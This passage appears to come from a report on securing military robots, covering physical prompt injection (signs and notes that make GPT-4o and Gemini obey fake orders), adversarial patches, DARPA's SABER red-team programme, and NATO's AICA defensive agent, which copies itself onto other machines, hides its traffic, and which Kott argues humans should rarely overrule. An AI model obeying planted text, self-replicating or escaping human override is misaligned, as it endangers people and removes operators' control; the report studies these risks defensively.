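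Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, measured this trade-off with signs meant to make a drone's model choose the wrong roof for an emergency landing. Signs each designed for a single picture fooled OpenAI's GPT-4o 84 per cent of the time in those pictures and 48 per cent in new ones. A sign designed for many pictures fooled it 73 per cent of the time in the original set and 71 per cent in new ones. An attacker who doesn't know exactly how the drone will approach should therefore prefer a sign designed for many pictures.

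Physical attacks are harder for the defender too. A patch may completely change a small part of the picture, so a model that withstands every change up to a small ε may still fail. The defender's model also has to be right from every distance and angle, while the attacker may need only one error at the moment of firing or landing.

The attacker may not need to see the whole mission either. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed a fixed patch from only the first 40 camera frames of a task. The attack made OpenVLA fail in 72 to 90 per cent of simulated runs, depending on the kind of task, and markedly reduced success rates in tests on physical robots. But the researchers used information from inside the model and frames from the robot's own camera, which an enemy normally wouldn't have without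 capturing the model or breaking into the robot.

Adding cameras can make a robot more vulnerable to attack. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that an adversarial object cut a robot's success rate by 14 to 19 per cent when it was in view of one camera and by 31 to 40 per cent when it was in view of three. The same object misled all the cameras, so each extra camera gave the attacker another way to disrupt the robot. The object did more damage through a camera on the robot's wrist than through one overhead, probably because the robot relies more on the wrist camera.

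### Robots that read signs

Some robots now use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, which other software turns into movement. A vision-language-action model, such as OpenVLA, produces the movement commands directly. These models let a soldier give a robot orders in plain language, but they can also read a sign put up by the enemy and may act on it as if it were an order.

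This kind of attack is a form of prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model is only supposed to examine. Burbano and colleagues tried it on a small physical vehicle that should have stopped because another vehicle blocked its way. They placed a printed sign with an instruction to proceed on or beside the obstacle, then tested the model's decisions on photographs taken by the vehicle's camera in good and bad light.

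GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the danger of a collision but still instructed the vehicle to proceed, explaining that the sign suggested it was safe. The model read the sign correctly but wrongly treated it as authoritative.

The same researchers simulated a drone choosing between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always picked the clear roof, but when a sign declared the other roof safe, it chose that one in 92 per cent of runs. They also gave a drone's tracking software pictures of a civilian car with a false police label. On pictures not used to design the attack, GPT-4o accepted the wrong car 91 per cent of the time. False markings have long been used in war, and a drone that can read them may be easier to deceive than one that only compares shapes.

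Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They showed three models photographs of the table and asked what the arm should do, but didn't move the arm. Notes that looked like labels never worked. Notes written to look like orders from an operator, a safety rule or the system itself misled GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 57 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on how the researchers worded the real command.

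| Study | Model | What the researchers tested | Attack succeeded | Same error without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | GPT-4o | Physical vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 87.8% | 4.3% |
| Burbano and colleagues | GPT-4o | Physical vehicle, sign beside the obstacle | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| Burbano and colleagues | InternVL | Physical vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 54.3% | 17.4% |
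| Burbano and colleagues | InternVL | Physical vehicle, sign beside the obstacle | 42.1% | 17.4% |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Photographs of a real workspace | 27.0% | 0% |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Photographs of a real workspace | 29.4% | 0% |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B | Photographs of a real workspace | 5.0% | 0% |

GPT-4o's rates differ so much between the two studies partly because Burbano and colleagues searched for the most effective wording and appearance, while Samarakoon and colleagues averaged over 20 fixed notes, many of which never worked. All the models tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026. The rates show that the weakness is real, but they are a poor guide to how often the attacks would work on a newer model.

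Samarakoon and colleagues also explain why the models differed. An attack succeeds roughly as often as the model mentions the note in its reasoning, multiplied by how often it obeys a note it has mentioned:

- GPT-4o: 35.1% × 76.7% ≈ 27%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 52.1% × 56.4% ≈ 29%
- Qwen3-VL-32B: 24.2% × 20.7% ≈ 5%

GPT-4o detected fewer notes than Gemini but followed more of those it detected. A future version with better vision could therefore become easier to hijack unless it also learned whose instructions to follow. More detailed commands didn't make the models safer. When the operator spelled out the sorting rule, attacks on Gemini succeeded 41 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a simple command, partly because a note could change the stated rule.

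### Training against attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. In mathematical terms, they look for the weights θ that make the worst case as mild as possible:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attacker's best move, and the outer minimum represents the defender's reply. Training takes much longer because the computer must search for a new attack at each step, and the trained model is usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. For a drone that meets ordinary pictures far more often than attacks, the lost accuracy may outweigh the added protection. The protection also applies mainly to the kinds of change used in training, so a large printed sign may still mislead a model trained against faint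 noise.

Defences often look much stronger before someone designs an attack specifically for them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, and completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh. Many of these defences made the usual search for an attack harder without removing the model's weakness. Adversarial training held up better, but its success rate against known attacks is only an estimate of how well it will work against new ones.

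### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness replaces that estimate with a proof. A common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the model's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading answer appears with probability of at least q, which must be more than one half, then no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

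R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the model labels 84 per cent of the noisy copies "truck", R is about 0.5, measured with p = 2. Engineers estimate q from a sample, so the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong. Apart from that chance, it holds for any change smaller than R, even if the attacker knows the model, the method and σ.

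A radius of 0.5 is very small. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in the earlier picture, each can change by about a third of the smallest step in an image file. Wang and colleagues used a patch of 42 by 42 pixels. If such a patch changed every colour value it covered by half its range, the total change would be about 36, more than 70 times the certified radius.

Some certificates cover patches instead. They typically rely on hiding different parts of the image in turn and checking whether the model's answer stays the same, which can protect against one patch up to a stated size. But a patch looks bigger as a drone approaches it, so the guarantee may no longer hold just when the drone has to act. Burbano and colleagues suggest that hiding parts of the image might also work against misleading signs, though they haven't tested it.

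The noise that makes the proof possible also lowers accuracy, and a robot may have to run the model hundreds or thousands of times to certify one answer. A small drone may not have the time or battery for that. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer won't change, so a model that mistakes a bus for a truck can still have that answer certified.

### Instructions in the scene

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences against their notes. Instructing the model to ignore any instructions in the picture cut the success rate of attacks from 27.0 to 6.7 per cent on GPT-4o and from 29.4 to 0.3 per cent on Gemini. With a separate query asking the same model to check its plan, the rates were 4.1 per cent on GPT-4o and 2.9 per cent on Gemini. Covering all the text in the picture before the model processed it stopped every attack on all three models.

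None of these defences reduced performance on the sorting task, but that task didn't require the arm to read anything. A military robot might need to read a road sign, a label on a crate or a warning about mines. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows the danger of ignoring such text. A robot arm running GPT-4o was about to move a toy despite a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. In another trial, irrelevant words in a nearby artwork made it refuse a legitimate request. The paper's defence, which tries to separate relevant warnings from misleading text, handled both cases, but two cases are little evidence that it works in general.

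Samarakoon and colleagues also didn't redesign their notes to get past the defences. An attacker who knew that a robot covered up text could look for writing that the text detector missed but the model could still read.

Burbano and colleagues argue that authenticating instructions works only if the robot knows in advance everyone it should obey, which is unrealistic on a public street. A military robot is in a better position, because its commanders can give it a short list of authorised users. It can then treat a sign as evidence about the world and never as an order. But it still has to decide whether to believe the sign, which could falsely mark a bridge as safe.

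### Comparing sensors and checking origins

A robot can also compare readings from sensors that work on different principles. Ink that fools a colour camera may be nearly invisible to a thermal camera, and a flat picture of a truck has the wrong shape for lidar. An attacker who knows about the second sensor has to build something that deceives both, such as a heated, three-dimensional decoy. Such a decoy is harder to make than a printed patch, but armies have long experience with decoys.

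Requiring both sensors to agree also causes mistakes. If each sensor independently misses 5 per cent of real trucks, the drone will miss nearly 10 per cent. Lidar and thermal cameras also add weight and cost. As with the Hornet Mini's altimeter, the second sensor helps much less if the software combines the readings before anything checks them.

Poisoned data and hidden triggers require a different check. Provenance records show where data and models came from and who has changed them. A digital signature, like the one that protects firmware, lets the robot reject a model that someone has swapped on a server or maintenance laptop. This signature check works even if the attacker knows how it is done, as long as the signing key is safe.

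But a signature can't show that a model was clean when its developer signed it. Nor would records of where data came from expose pictures of a scene the enemy staged, since the army's own drone took them. Good records still help after someone discovers poisoned data, because they show which models to withdraw and retrain. To keep them, developers must document every data source and may have to give up convenient free models whose training data nobody can trace.

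In March 2026 the US Army was still asking companies for help defending against poisoned data and manipulated inputs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026).

To protect a model from theft, designers can encrypt its stored weights, keep the key in a protected chip and erase the key if someone opens the case. The model still has to be readable somewhere while it runs, so a well-equipped laboratory may recover it. An attacker could also disable the robot by triggering the automatic erasure. Giving different robots different models would limit the damage from one capture, but engineers would have to train and test each model.

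### SABER's attempt to measure the danger

Most of these results come from laboratories, and a battlefield may be harder for the attacker. Earlier researchers often assumed that the attacker already had the model's weights and full control of its inputs. An enemy first has to get the weights, and then has to deliver the attack in mud, glare and changing weather. In 2025 DARPA started Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to investigate whether such conditions make attacks harder. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the program's premise was that the operational security risks of military AI "remain largely unknown".

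SABER is creating a red team rather than building defences. The team can use physical objects, attacks on learned models, cyber attacks and electronic warfare, which DARPA collectively calls PACE. It might, for example, break into a computer to copy a model's weights, use them to design a patch, and place the patch on the vehicle's route. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) quotes the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that nobody had fully explored how an enemy might combine such methods.

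In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to potential contractors, Bastian (2025) marks eight weak points between a sensor and a model's final decision. They include staged scenes, the sensors and their data links, the training database, the model, and the feed that supplies it with images in the field. He later said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had concentrated too much on the model. That seems right, since poisoning and theft both begin outside the model.

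The programme has two nine-month exercises. In the first, a driverless ground vehicle must cross rough terrain while the red team tries to lower its average speed. In the second, the red team tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The ground vehicle has cameras, lidar, radar and other sensors, while the drones have ordinary cameras and perhaps thermal ones, so the results may also show how much extra sensors help.

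Each exercise consists of four experiments, each lasting about a week, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The red team starts with existing tools to set a baseline, then adds new ones. DARPA's call for proposals promises the team no passwords, model weights or ready-made backdoors in advance. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the experiments will vary how much the attackers know. That would help separate attacks any enemy could try from those that require a captured robot.

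DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the robot's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the θ values are weights that add up to one. If the attack halves a vehicle's speed, P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5 and the three weights are equal, R is 2. The target for the last experiment is a 40 per cent improvement over the baseline, which here means an R of 2.8.

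The team could reach 2.8 without slowing the vehicle any further by cutting both T and C to about 0.29. An attack that needs fewer resources matters to an army that faces it many times, but a commander would want to see the three numbers separately. Bastian's slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational risk, which is confusing because 1/R falls as the attacks improve, so a lower value means more risk.

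SABER's rules leave out some of an enemy's best options. The red team has to attack through the robot's AI, so it may alter a model's weights to change where a vehicle steers but may not attack the steering directly. This makes sense for a study of AI, but a real enemy would choose whichever was easier. SABER also concentrates on smaller models that classify what sensors detect, and excludes foundation models. Even excellent results would therefore reveal little about robots that follow instructions on printed signs.

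By early December 2026 DARPA had published no results from either exercise. The work started later than the 2025 announcement might suggest. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates the contract with the defence company BAE Systems to 1 February 2026, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) gives its value as $3.9 million. Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks for the programme, announced a $4 million contract in May.

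If February was the first month of DARPA's planned schedule, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. The public may never see the detailed results, because participants need security clearances and DARPA has to approve any publication. For now, outsiders have strong evidence that these attacks work in laboratories and almost none about how often they would work in combat.

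### Adding rules and assuring foundation models

Two other DARPA programmes work on the design of learned systems. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) combines learned models with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to stated facts. For example, if a learned model classified an object in the middle of a lake as a truck, a rule that trucks don't float would make that result doubtful. Engineers can inspect such rules and sometimes prove things about them, which is much harder to do with a learned model's large set of weights.

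An attacker would then have to produce an error that also fits the rules. That blocks some crude attacks, but a falsely detected truck on a real road would pass. The reasoning also depends on facts supplied by learned models, so if the same patch corrupts the detection of both the truck and the road, the false scene will still satisfy the rules.

Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON) covers robots run by foundation models, which SABER leaves out. It looks for ways to justify confidence that these robots will do what their operators intend, including in places their designers didn't plan for. This is harder than certifying an image classifier, because the same order can require different actions in different places. A simple trusted controller could keep such a robot inside a permitted area or away from people, but it couldn't check whether the robot had picked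 up the right crate.

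## What can an on-board software agent do against malware?

Isolation can confine malware to one program, but someone or something still has to notice the malware, choose a response and repair the damage. In 2016 a NATO research group began to design the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), which could do this on a vehicle cut off from human specialists. The group's main document, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0*, is a design that sets out what such an agent must be able to do, partly so that agents from different NATO countries could work together.

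AICA protects the computers on a single vehicle, including the small processors inside its sensors and motors. It looks for malicious software but not odd physical behaviour, so a drone would still need another monitor to detect false sensor readings. AICA is meant to defeat malware that has already got in, whereas the programs in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge contest found and fixed flaws in other software.

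### One infection on an isolated truck

The architecture describes malware that reaches a parked military vehicle from an infected maintenance computer. Suppose a driverless truck suffers the same attack, but the malware stays inactive until the truck is on the road and keeping radio silence. The malware starts on the computer that drives the truck and scans the internal network for the mission computer, which holds the truck's orders. It then breaks in, alters a configuration file and tries to reach the radio.

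Each of these computers runs an agent with five main functions: sensing, planning, negotiation, execution and learning. Through sensing, the agent on the driving computer records network traffic, file transfers and changes to settings, and compares them with known patterns. It detects a network scan that nobody scheduled and treats it as a possible attack. The agent on the mission computer later detects that a configuration file has changed outside planned maintenance.

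The agent plans several possible responses, compares them with its goals and the truck's situation, drops steps that don't fit and adds precautions. In one of the architecture's examples, a vehicle is parked and its owners mainly want to know who is attacking, so the agent plants a fake password file and watches whether anyone opens it. In another, the vehicle is in combat and the agent restores an altered file from a backup. If there is no time to plan, Kott would have the agent fall back on fixed rules that tie a condition to an action.

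The agents inside the truck negotiate with each other first. The agent on the driving computer warns the others, and the agent on the radio then refuses any change to its settings without the higher privileges needed for a recovery, so the malware can't take over the radio. Agents on different vehicles can also propose, accept or reject a joint plan, but they can't do so here because of radio silence.

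An agent that can transmit has to decide how long to wait for an answer. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott wrote a hypothetical timeline of such a case, which the architecture reprints as an appendix. Their agent detects something suspicious after 0.2 seconds and contacts headquarters almost at once. At 3 seconds it stops waiting for headquarters and asks two neighbouring agents. At 10 seconds it stops waiting for them too, and at 12 it acts alone. The times are invented, but they illustrate the real problem that malware is free to work while the agent waits, which here takes up most of the 12 seconds.

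The agent needs administrator rights to execute its actions, because it may have to delete programs, reinstall software or close connections. Each action should either finish completely or change nothing, so that a failure halfway through doesn't leave the truck in a worse state. The agent then checks whether the action worked and what else it affected. In the timeline, the agent isn't sure of its diagnosis, so it diverts the suspected malware into a honeypot (a decoy environment where the agent can watch it) instead of deleting it.

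Finally, the agent learns by comparing the result with its goals, but it could learn the wrong lesson. De Lucia and colleagues warn that an agent whose calls to headquarters keep failing might conclude that it should stop making them. The architecture also suggests that a parked vehicle could practise, for example by closing and reopening a network port to see what stops working, but describes this as unsuitable for most military situations.

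### Copies that move between machines

At 23 seconds, after the agent has dealt with the malware, one of the neighbours finally replies, but its message has an invalid signature. The agent concludes that the neighbour is compromised, quarantines it and, at about 28 seconds, overwrites it with a copy of itself.

That conclusion is hasty, because anyone can send a badly signed message in the neighbour's name, and malware that controlled the neighbour and its keys could probably have signed the message correctly. An enemy might therefore use forged replies to make healthy agents overwrite one another. The agent also breaks the architecture's rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on the computer where it runs.

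A defender that copies itself to other machines also resembles a virus, and critics had rejected earlier proposals for "good viruses". Kott replies that AICA is not a virus because it copies itself only under exceptional, specified conditions, and only between friendly computers that have authorised it. According to the architecture document, the usual concerns don't apply to military networks, where any drawbacks must be weighed against the death or destruction an enemy could cause.

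Kott's distinction is reasonable for an agent that works as intended. In the timeline, the receiving computer already has a place for agents to run and checks the copy cryptographically before accepting it, which makes the process more like a signed software update than an infection. But the main worry is an agent that doesn't work as intended. De Lucia and colleagues themselves mention the Morris worm and Stuxnet, which both spread beyond the networks their makers intended. They suggest that several machines should approve each copy and that a copy outside its permitted network should delete itself, but say the combined effect of such controls needs more research.

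Military necessity is a less convincing argument for letting agents copy themselves, because a runaway program could do more harm on a military network than on most others. An army could also get much of the benefit without self-copying by giving each machine a protected, clean copy of its own agent.

### Hiding and protecting the agent

Malware designed for systems with a defensive agent will try to find and disable the agent, so the architecture requires the agent to be as hard to observe as possible. In the design by De Lucia and colleagues, the agent encrypts its messages, splits them into small pieces and hides them in ordinary traffic. Headquarters changes its network address according to a rule shared only with the agents.

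The agent in this design also runs outside the operating system it protects. If it ran inside, malware could switch it off or feed it false information, as malware already does to antivirus programs. But the agent still has to be on the same physical device, since a monitor elsewhere on the network couldn't inspect the files.

Concealment will not last if the enemy captures a vehicle and studies the agent in a laboratory. Concealment also makes the agent harder to supervise. The architecture requires the agent to report enough data for a controller to judge whether it is trustworthy, but each report gives malware another chance to detect the agent.

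A more serious objection is that the agent itself is an attractive target. It must be able to observe and influence every computer it protects, so anyone who takes it over gains the same power. Kott calls AICA "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". He answers that the agent has to defend itself, stay hidden and recover when an attack damages it. These measures make a takeover less likely but don't reduce what the attacker gains from one.

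Isolation could limit the damage if malware compromised the agent itself. On a kernel such as seL4, which the Little Bird's engineers used, designers could divide the agent into separate programs. The program that examines suspicious files is the most exposed to attack, so it would have no power to change anything. A much smaller program, perhaps with a proof of correctness, would carry out requests from a short list of permitted actions. The architecture allows this kind of division, since a group of specialised agents could share the functions of one. However, an agent with a short list of actions can repair less.

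### When an alarm justifies a shutdown

Suppose one computer in 1,000 is infected, and a detector is right 99 per cent of the time, whether the computer is infected or clean. Most people would take an alarm from this detector as near proof of infection. But among 100,000 computers, 100 are infected and 99 of those set off an alarm. Of the 99,900 clean ones, 1 per cent, or 999, also set off an alarm. The chance that an alarm is genuine is therefore:

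99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9 per cent

Whether the agent should act also depends on the costs. Say that shutting down the computer costs 10, whether or not the shutdown turns out to be needless, and that an untreated infection costs 100. If p is the probability of infection, leaving the computer on has an expected cost of 100 × p. Shutting down is then the better choice if:

100 × p > 10, or p > 10 per cent

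After one alarm, the expected cost of doing nothing is about 9, slightly less than the cost of a shutdown. Neither option is good, so the agent should look for more evidence. Suppose it runs a second check that is equally accurate and independent of the first. If that also raises an alarm, the chance of infection becomes:

(0.09 × 0.99) / (0.09 × 0.99 + 0.91 × 0.01) ≈ 91 per cent

The agent should now shut the computer down. If the second check finds nothing, the chance falls back to one in 1,000. An agent that runs the check and acts on the result has an expected loss of about 1.1. The second check is therefore worth making as long as the check and the delay together add less than about 8 to the expected loss.

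The two checks must be independent. A second program that looks for the same pattern in the same traffic will tend to make the same errors as the first. A better second check would use a different kind of evidence, such as whether a system file still matches its original version.

The right decision also depends on the situation. If intelligence reports suggest that one computer in 100 is infected, a single alarm means a 50 per cent chance that the computer is infected, and the agent should act at once. If the computer is flying a drone, shutting it down could do as much harm as the infection, so even certainty that it is infected wouldn't justify a shutdown. The agent would first need a safe way to hand over control.

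An enemy can exploit the decision rule by provoking false alarms. If an enemy can trigger the detector on one clean computer in ten, the chance that an alarm means infection drops from 9 per cent to less than 1 per cent. An agent that doesn't account for this may shut down healthy computers one after another. The agent should give little weight to evidence that an outsider can create, such as strange network messages, and more to evidence that requires access to the computer, such as an altered program file.

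The agent may damage its own vehicle even without enemy interference. According to the architecture, an agent could "break" a friendly computer or delete important data. Kott replies that users must weigh this risk against the losses if the agent does nothing, but admits that this answer is not fully comforting. Theron and colleagues want the agent to have a fail-safe mode and, as a last resort, to destroy itself. In another appendix to the architecture, Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar suggest keeping weapons physically separate from anything the agent controls and having three versions of an agent vote on each action. Voting would catch a fault in one version, but a well-made provocation might fool all three.

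Kott thinks that letting a person overrule the agent would usually make things worse. He compares it to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps into the road. He argues that people are even less suited to reacting to cyber attacks than to driving, because attacks involve more information and happen faster. He would rather have people set the agent's goals and limits, test it thoroughly beforehand and adjust it between emergencies.

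The comparison works for responses that the agent must make within about a second, but many can wait longer. In the 28-second timeline, the agent waits for advice, and De Lucia and colleagues also describe a version that refers uncertain cases to a human analyst. A sensible compromise would let the agent block a connection on its own, which is easy to undo, but make it ask permission before deleting software whenever the radio works and there is time. Who may give that permission is both a legal and a technical question.

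### From design to prototype

Existing software does much less than the design calls for. AHEAD, an Italian research system described in the architecture as a partial version of AICA, places decoy services next to a computer's real ones and records anyone who interacts with them. By 2019 its decoys had reached the prototype stage, but the controller meant to plan and learn was still in development. AHEAD also could not negotiate with other agents.

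A later prototype, AICAproto21, combined open-source programs in separate containers. Kott reports that it could respond to "an indicated attack with a defensive action". This shows the parts can work together, but choosing an action after receiving a warning is a small part of the agent's job. Finding hidden malware, weighing uncertain evidence and recovering without breaking anything are much harder.

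### Defenders trained by trial and error

Researchers have made more progress on simulated office networks, mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They usually test these programs on the CAGE challenges, run by a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The challenges' simulator, CybORG, can also represent drones, but the fourth challenge uses an enterprise network with a headquarters, a contractor and two deployed sites.

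In that challenge, a team of five defenders protects different parts of the network for 500 steps. They can analyse a computer, set up decoys, remove malicious processes, block traffic or restore a machine to a clean state. The simulator subtracts points when users can't work or the attacker disrupts a service, so a perfect score would be zero.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, re-ran the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison. They also tried an attacker that moves faster and concentrates on damage.

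| Defender | Published score | Score when re-run | Score against the harsher attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −842.76 |

Testing confirmed the published scores, but both defenders lost about six times as much against the harsher attacker. A military defender will face enemies who study it, so its score against one familiar attacker is a poor measure of its value.

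Rice and colleagues also found that small differences in score mean little. Two runs of the same defender on the same 100 games could differ by 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separated the top two entries in the competition. The simulator deducts one point for each restoration, a penalty missing from the reward tables in its instructions. These deductions made up 41.4 per cent of KEEP's losses and most of the difference between KEEP and H-MARL.

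By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6 per cent of its restorations were correct. That may be tolerable in a simulator that deducts one point for each restoration, but restoring the wrong computer on a moving truck could stop it in front of the enemy. A defender trained with the simulator's penalties would have learned to act too readily for use on that truck.

The same study offers some support for outside supervision. Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor that knew exactly which computers were infected and ordered their restoration. When it waited until a defender was free, its orders recovered 59 per cent of KEEP's additional losses against the harsher attacker and 67 per cent of H-MARL's. When it gave orders at any time, they recovered only 49 per cent of KEEP's and 14 per cent of H-MARL's. H-MARL carried out 36 per cent of those orders, mostly because the simulator silently discards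 orders to a busy defender. A human supervisor wouldn't have perfect information and would also need to know whether an order had taken effect.

### Language models as defenders

A defender trained by reinforcement learning usually works well only on the network it trained on. A large language model already has general knowledge of computer security, so it might defend an unfamiliar network without new training. It can also explain its choices in words.

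Early results for language models as cyber defenders were poor. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested a team based on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model in the fourth CAGE challenge. Averaged over several attackers, it scored −2,547, compared with −493 for a team trained with KEEP's method. Against one attacker, it did worse than no defence. It also took about 104 times as long to run as the KEEP-trained team.

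Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, performed better when it worked alongside four trained defenders, but it sometimes misidentified which defender had sent a warning. It also avoided restoring computers, perhaps because its instructions said this would interrupt users. Castro and colleagues did not tell the models how the simulator would score them and ran each experiment only twice, so their results are a rough guide to what even those models could do.

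*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) divides the defender's job between a planner, which picks the part of the network to protect, and an executor, which decides whether to set up a decoy there, isolate a computer or do nothing. The defender receives a penalty of 10 for isolating a clean computer and 50 if the attacker carries out its final disruptive action, a trade-off much like the one in the worked example.

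The researchers tested six language models on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 computers. They gave the language models no extra training but retrained the reinforcement-learning defender for each network. The table shows the percentage of steps in which the attacker achieved its final aim, so lower is better.

| Planner and executor | 15 computers | 100 computers | 1,010 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
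| Reinforcement learning for both | 1.22 | 5.10 | 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B as planner, reinforcement learning as executor | 16.45 | 3.20 | 9.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B for both | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Trendyol-70B, specialised in cyber security, for both | 0.05 | 2.80 | 11.60 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, specialised in cyber security, for both | 0.15 | 3.20 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B for both | 3.80 | 3.90 | 2.95 |
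| Llama-3.2-3B for both | 4.45 | 5.75 | 14.10 |

The best language model almost completely stopped the attacker on all three networks, but only when it chose the actions as well as the area to defend. This suggests that a good plan helps little if it is carried out badly. Training in cyber security didn't reliably help, since the specialised 70-billion-parameter model did much worse than the general one on the largest network.

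For robots, the column for 15 computers matters most, because a vehicle carries only a handful of computers. Small models would be easier to fit on board, but Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B did worse than reinforcement learning with 15 computers. Foundation-Sec-8B did much better and nearly matched Llama-3.3-70B, although the attacker spread to new computers slightly more often against it than against reinforcement learning. Llama-3.3-70B ran on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that uses far too much power for a small drone. A truck or a ship could probably supply enough power, and small models may improve.

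Doppalapudi and colleagues used a scripted attacker and one random seed, so they can't show how much the results would vary by chance. The attacker also didn't try to manipulate the defender. Malware can write text into file names and logs, and a language model that reads them might follow hidden instructions, just as robots have obeyed printed signs. The separation between analysis and action suggested for AICA would be even more important for a defender that uses a language model.

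### The gap between simulators and vehicles

A simulator gives a defender an organized list of computers, alerts and possible actions. On a real vehicle, messages arrive in several formats, and an action may take longer than expected or fail. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports that most researchers who use such simulators never test their defenders anywhere else. Its own defender was trained in a simulator and then tested on a network of virtual machines, which is more demanding than a simulator but does not involve a real vehicle.

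Programs can perform worse when they move from one simulator to another. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) tested this with simulated attackers. One attacker won 99.1 per cent of its games in its home simulator but 47.4 per cent in a similar one, although the researchers had translated the observations and actions for it. It won none in a very different simulator. After the researchers added a step that learned to match the two simulators' data, a version of the attacker won all 20 games in the very different simulator, so better translation can close some of the gap. Defenders might transfer more or less easily than attackers, but they also have to cope with differences between simulators.

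Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that runs a reinforcement-learning defender in production. Among public programmes, Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) seems to have come closest to using such agents on military equipment. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, funded the programme for four years until March 2025. QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* explains that one group of contractors built the agents and another evaluated them, which reduces the risk that developers evaluate their own work.

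According to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), the building side alone awarded more than 100 research tasks worth over £20 million. In one task, a GPT-4 defender won 90 per cent of its games in one simulator and 100 per cent in another, though the newsletter doesn't define a win. It also reports that the defender performed as well in slightly altered surroundings only if its existing knowledge still applied.

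Other projects used systems closer to real machines. Cambridge Consultants simulated the standard electronics of British military vehicles and had agents work together to counter attacks on navigation and on messages between vehicles. BMT and ADSP installed their agents in Dstl's replica of a Royal Navy ship's control system. Frazer-Nash believes this was a world first for automated defence of a military control system.

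In the trial most relevant to robots, a "cyber first aid" agent ran on a Dstl drone system. Frazer-Nash, which built the agent with the company Exalens, reported in a newsletter "successful integration for cyber responses" in the first field trials and planned more trials for January 2025. So the agent could be connected to a real drone system and trigger responses. The newsletter doesn't include how many attacks the agent stopped, how often it raised false alarms or whether the drone was flying at the time.

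ARCD initially aimed for "Full Auto" cyber defence. Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) describes a more modest successor, a two-year project from July 2025 to develop tools that give human defenders, or future teams of humans and AI, a better picture of what is happening on their networks.

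## How does a robot keep working after a compromise, and how is that measured?

A defensive agent needs time to find malware and choose a response, and a drone can crash in that time. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to keep a robot safe without first identifying the intruder. A simple controller can take over, the robot can restart its software from a clean copy, or it can run several controllers so that a single attack is unlikely to defeat them all. All of these methods have to work quickly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of nearly two decades of research on resilience in cyber-physical systems, warns that a small disturbance in a sensor, program or network can spread through a robot's estimation and control until the robot becomes unstable.

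### A simple controller in reserve

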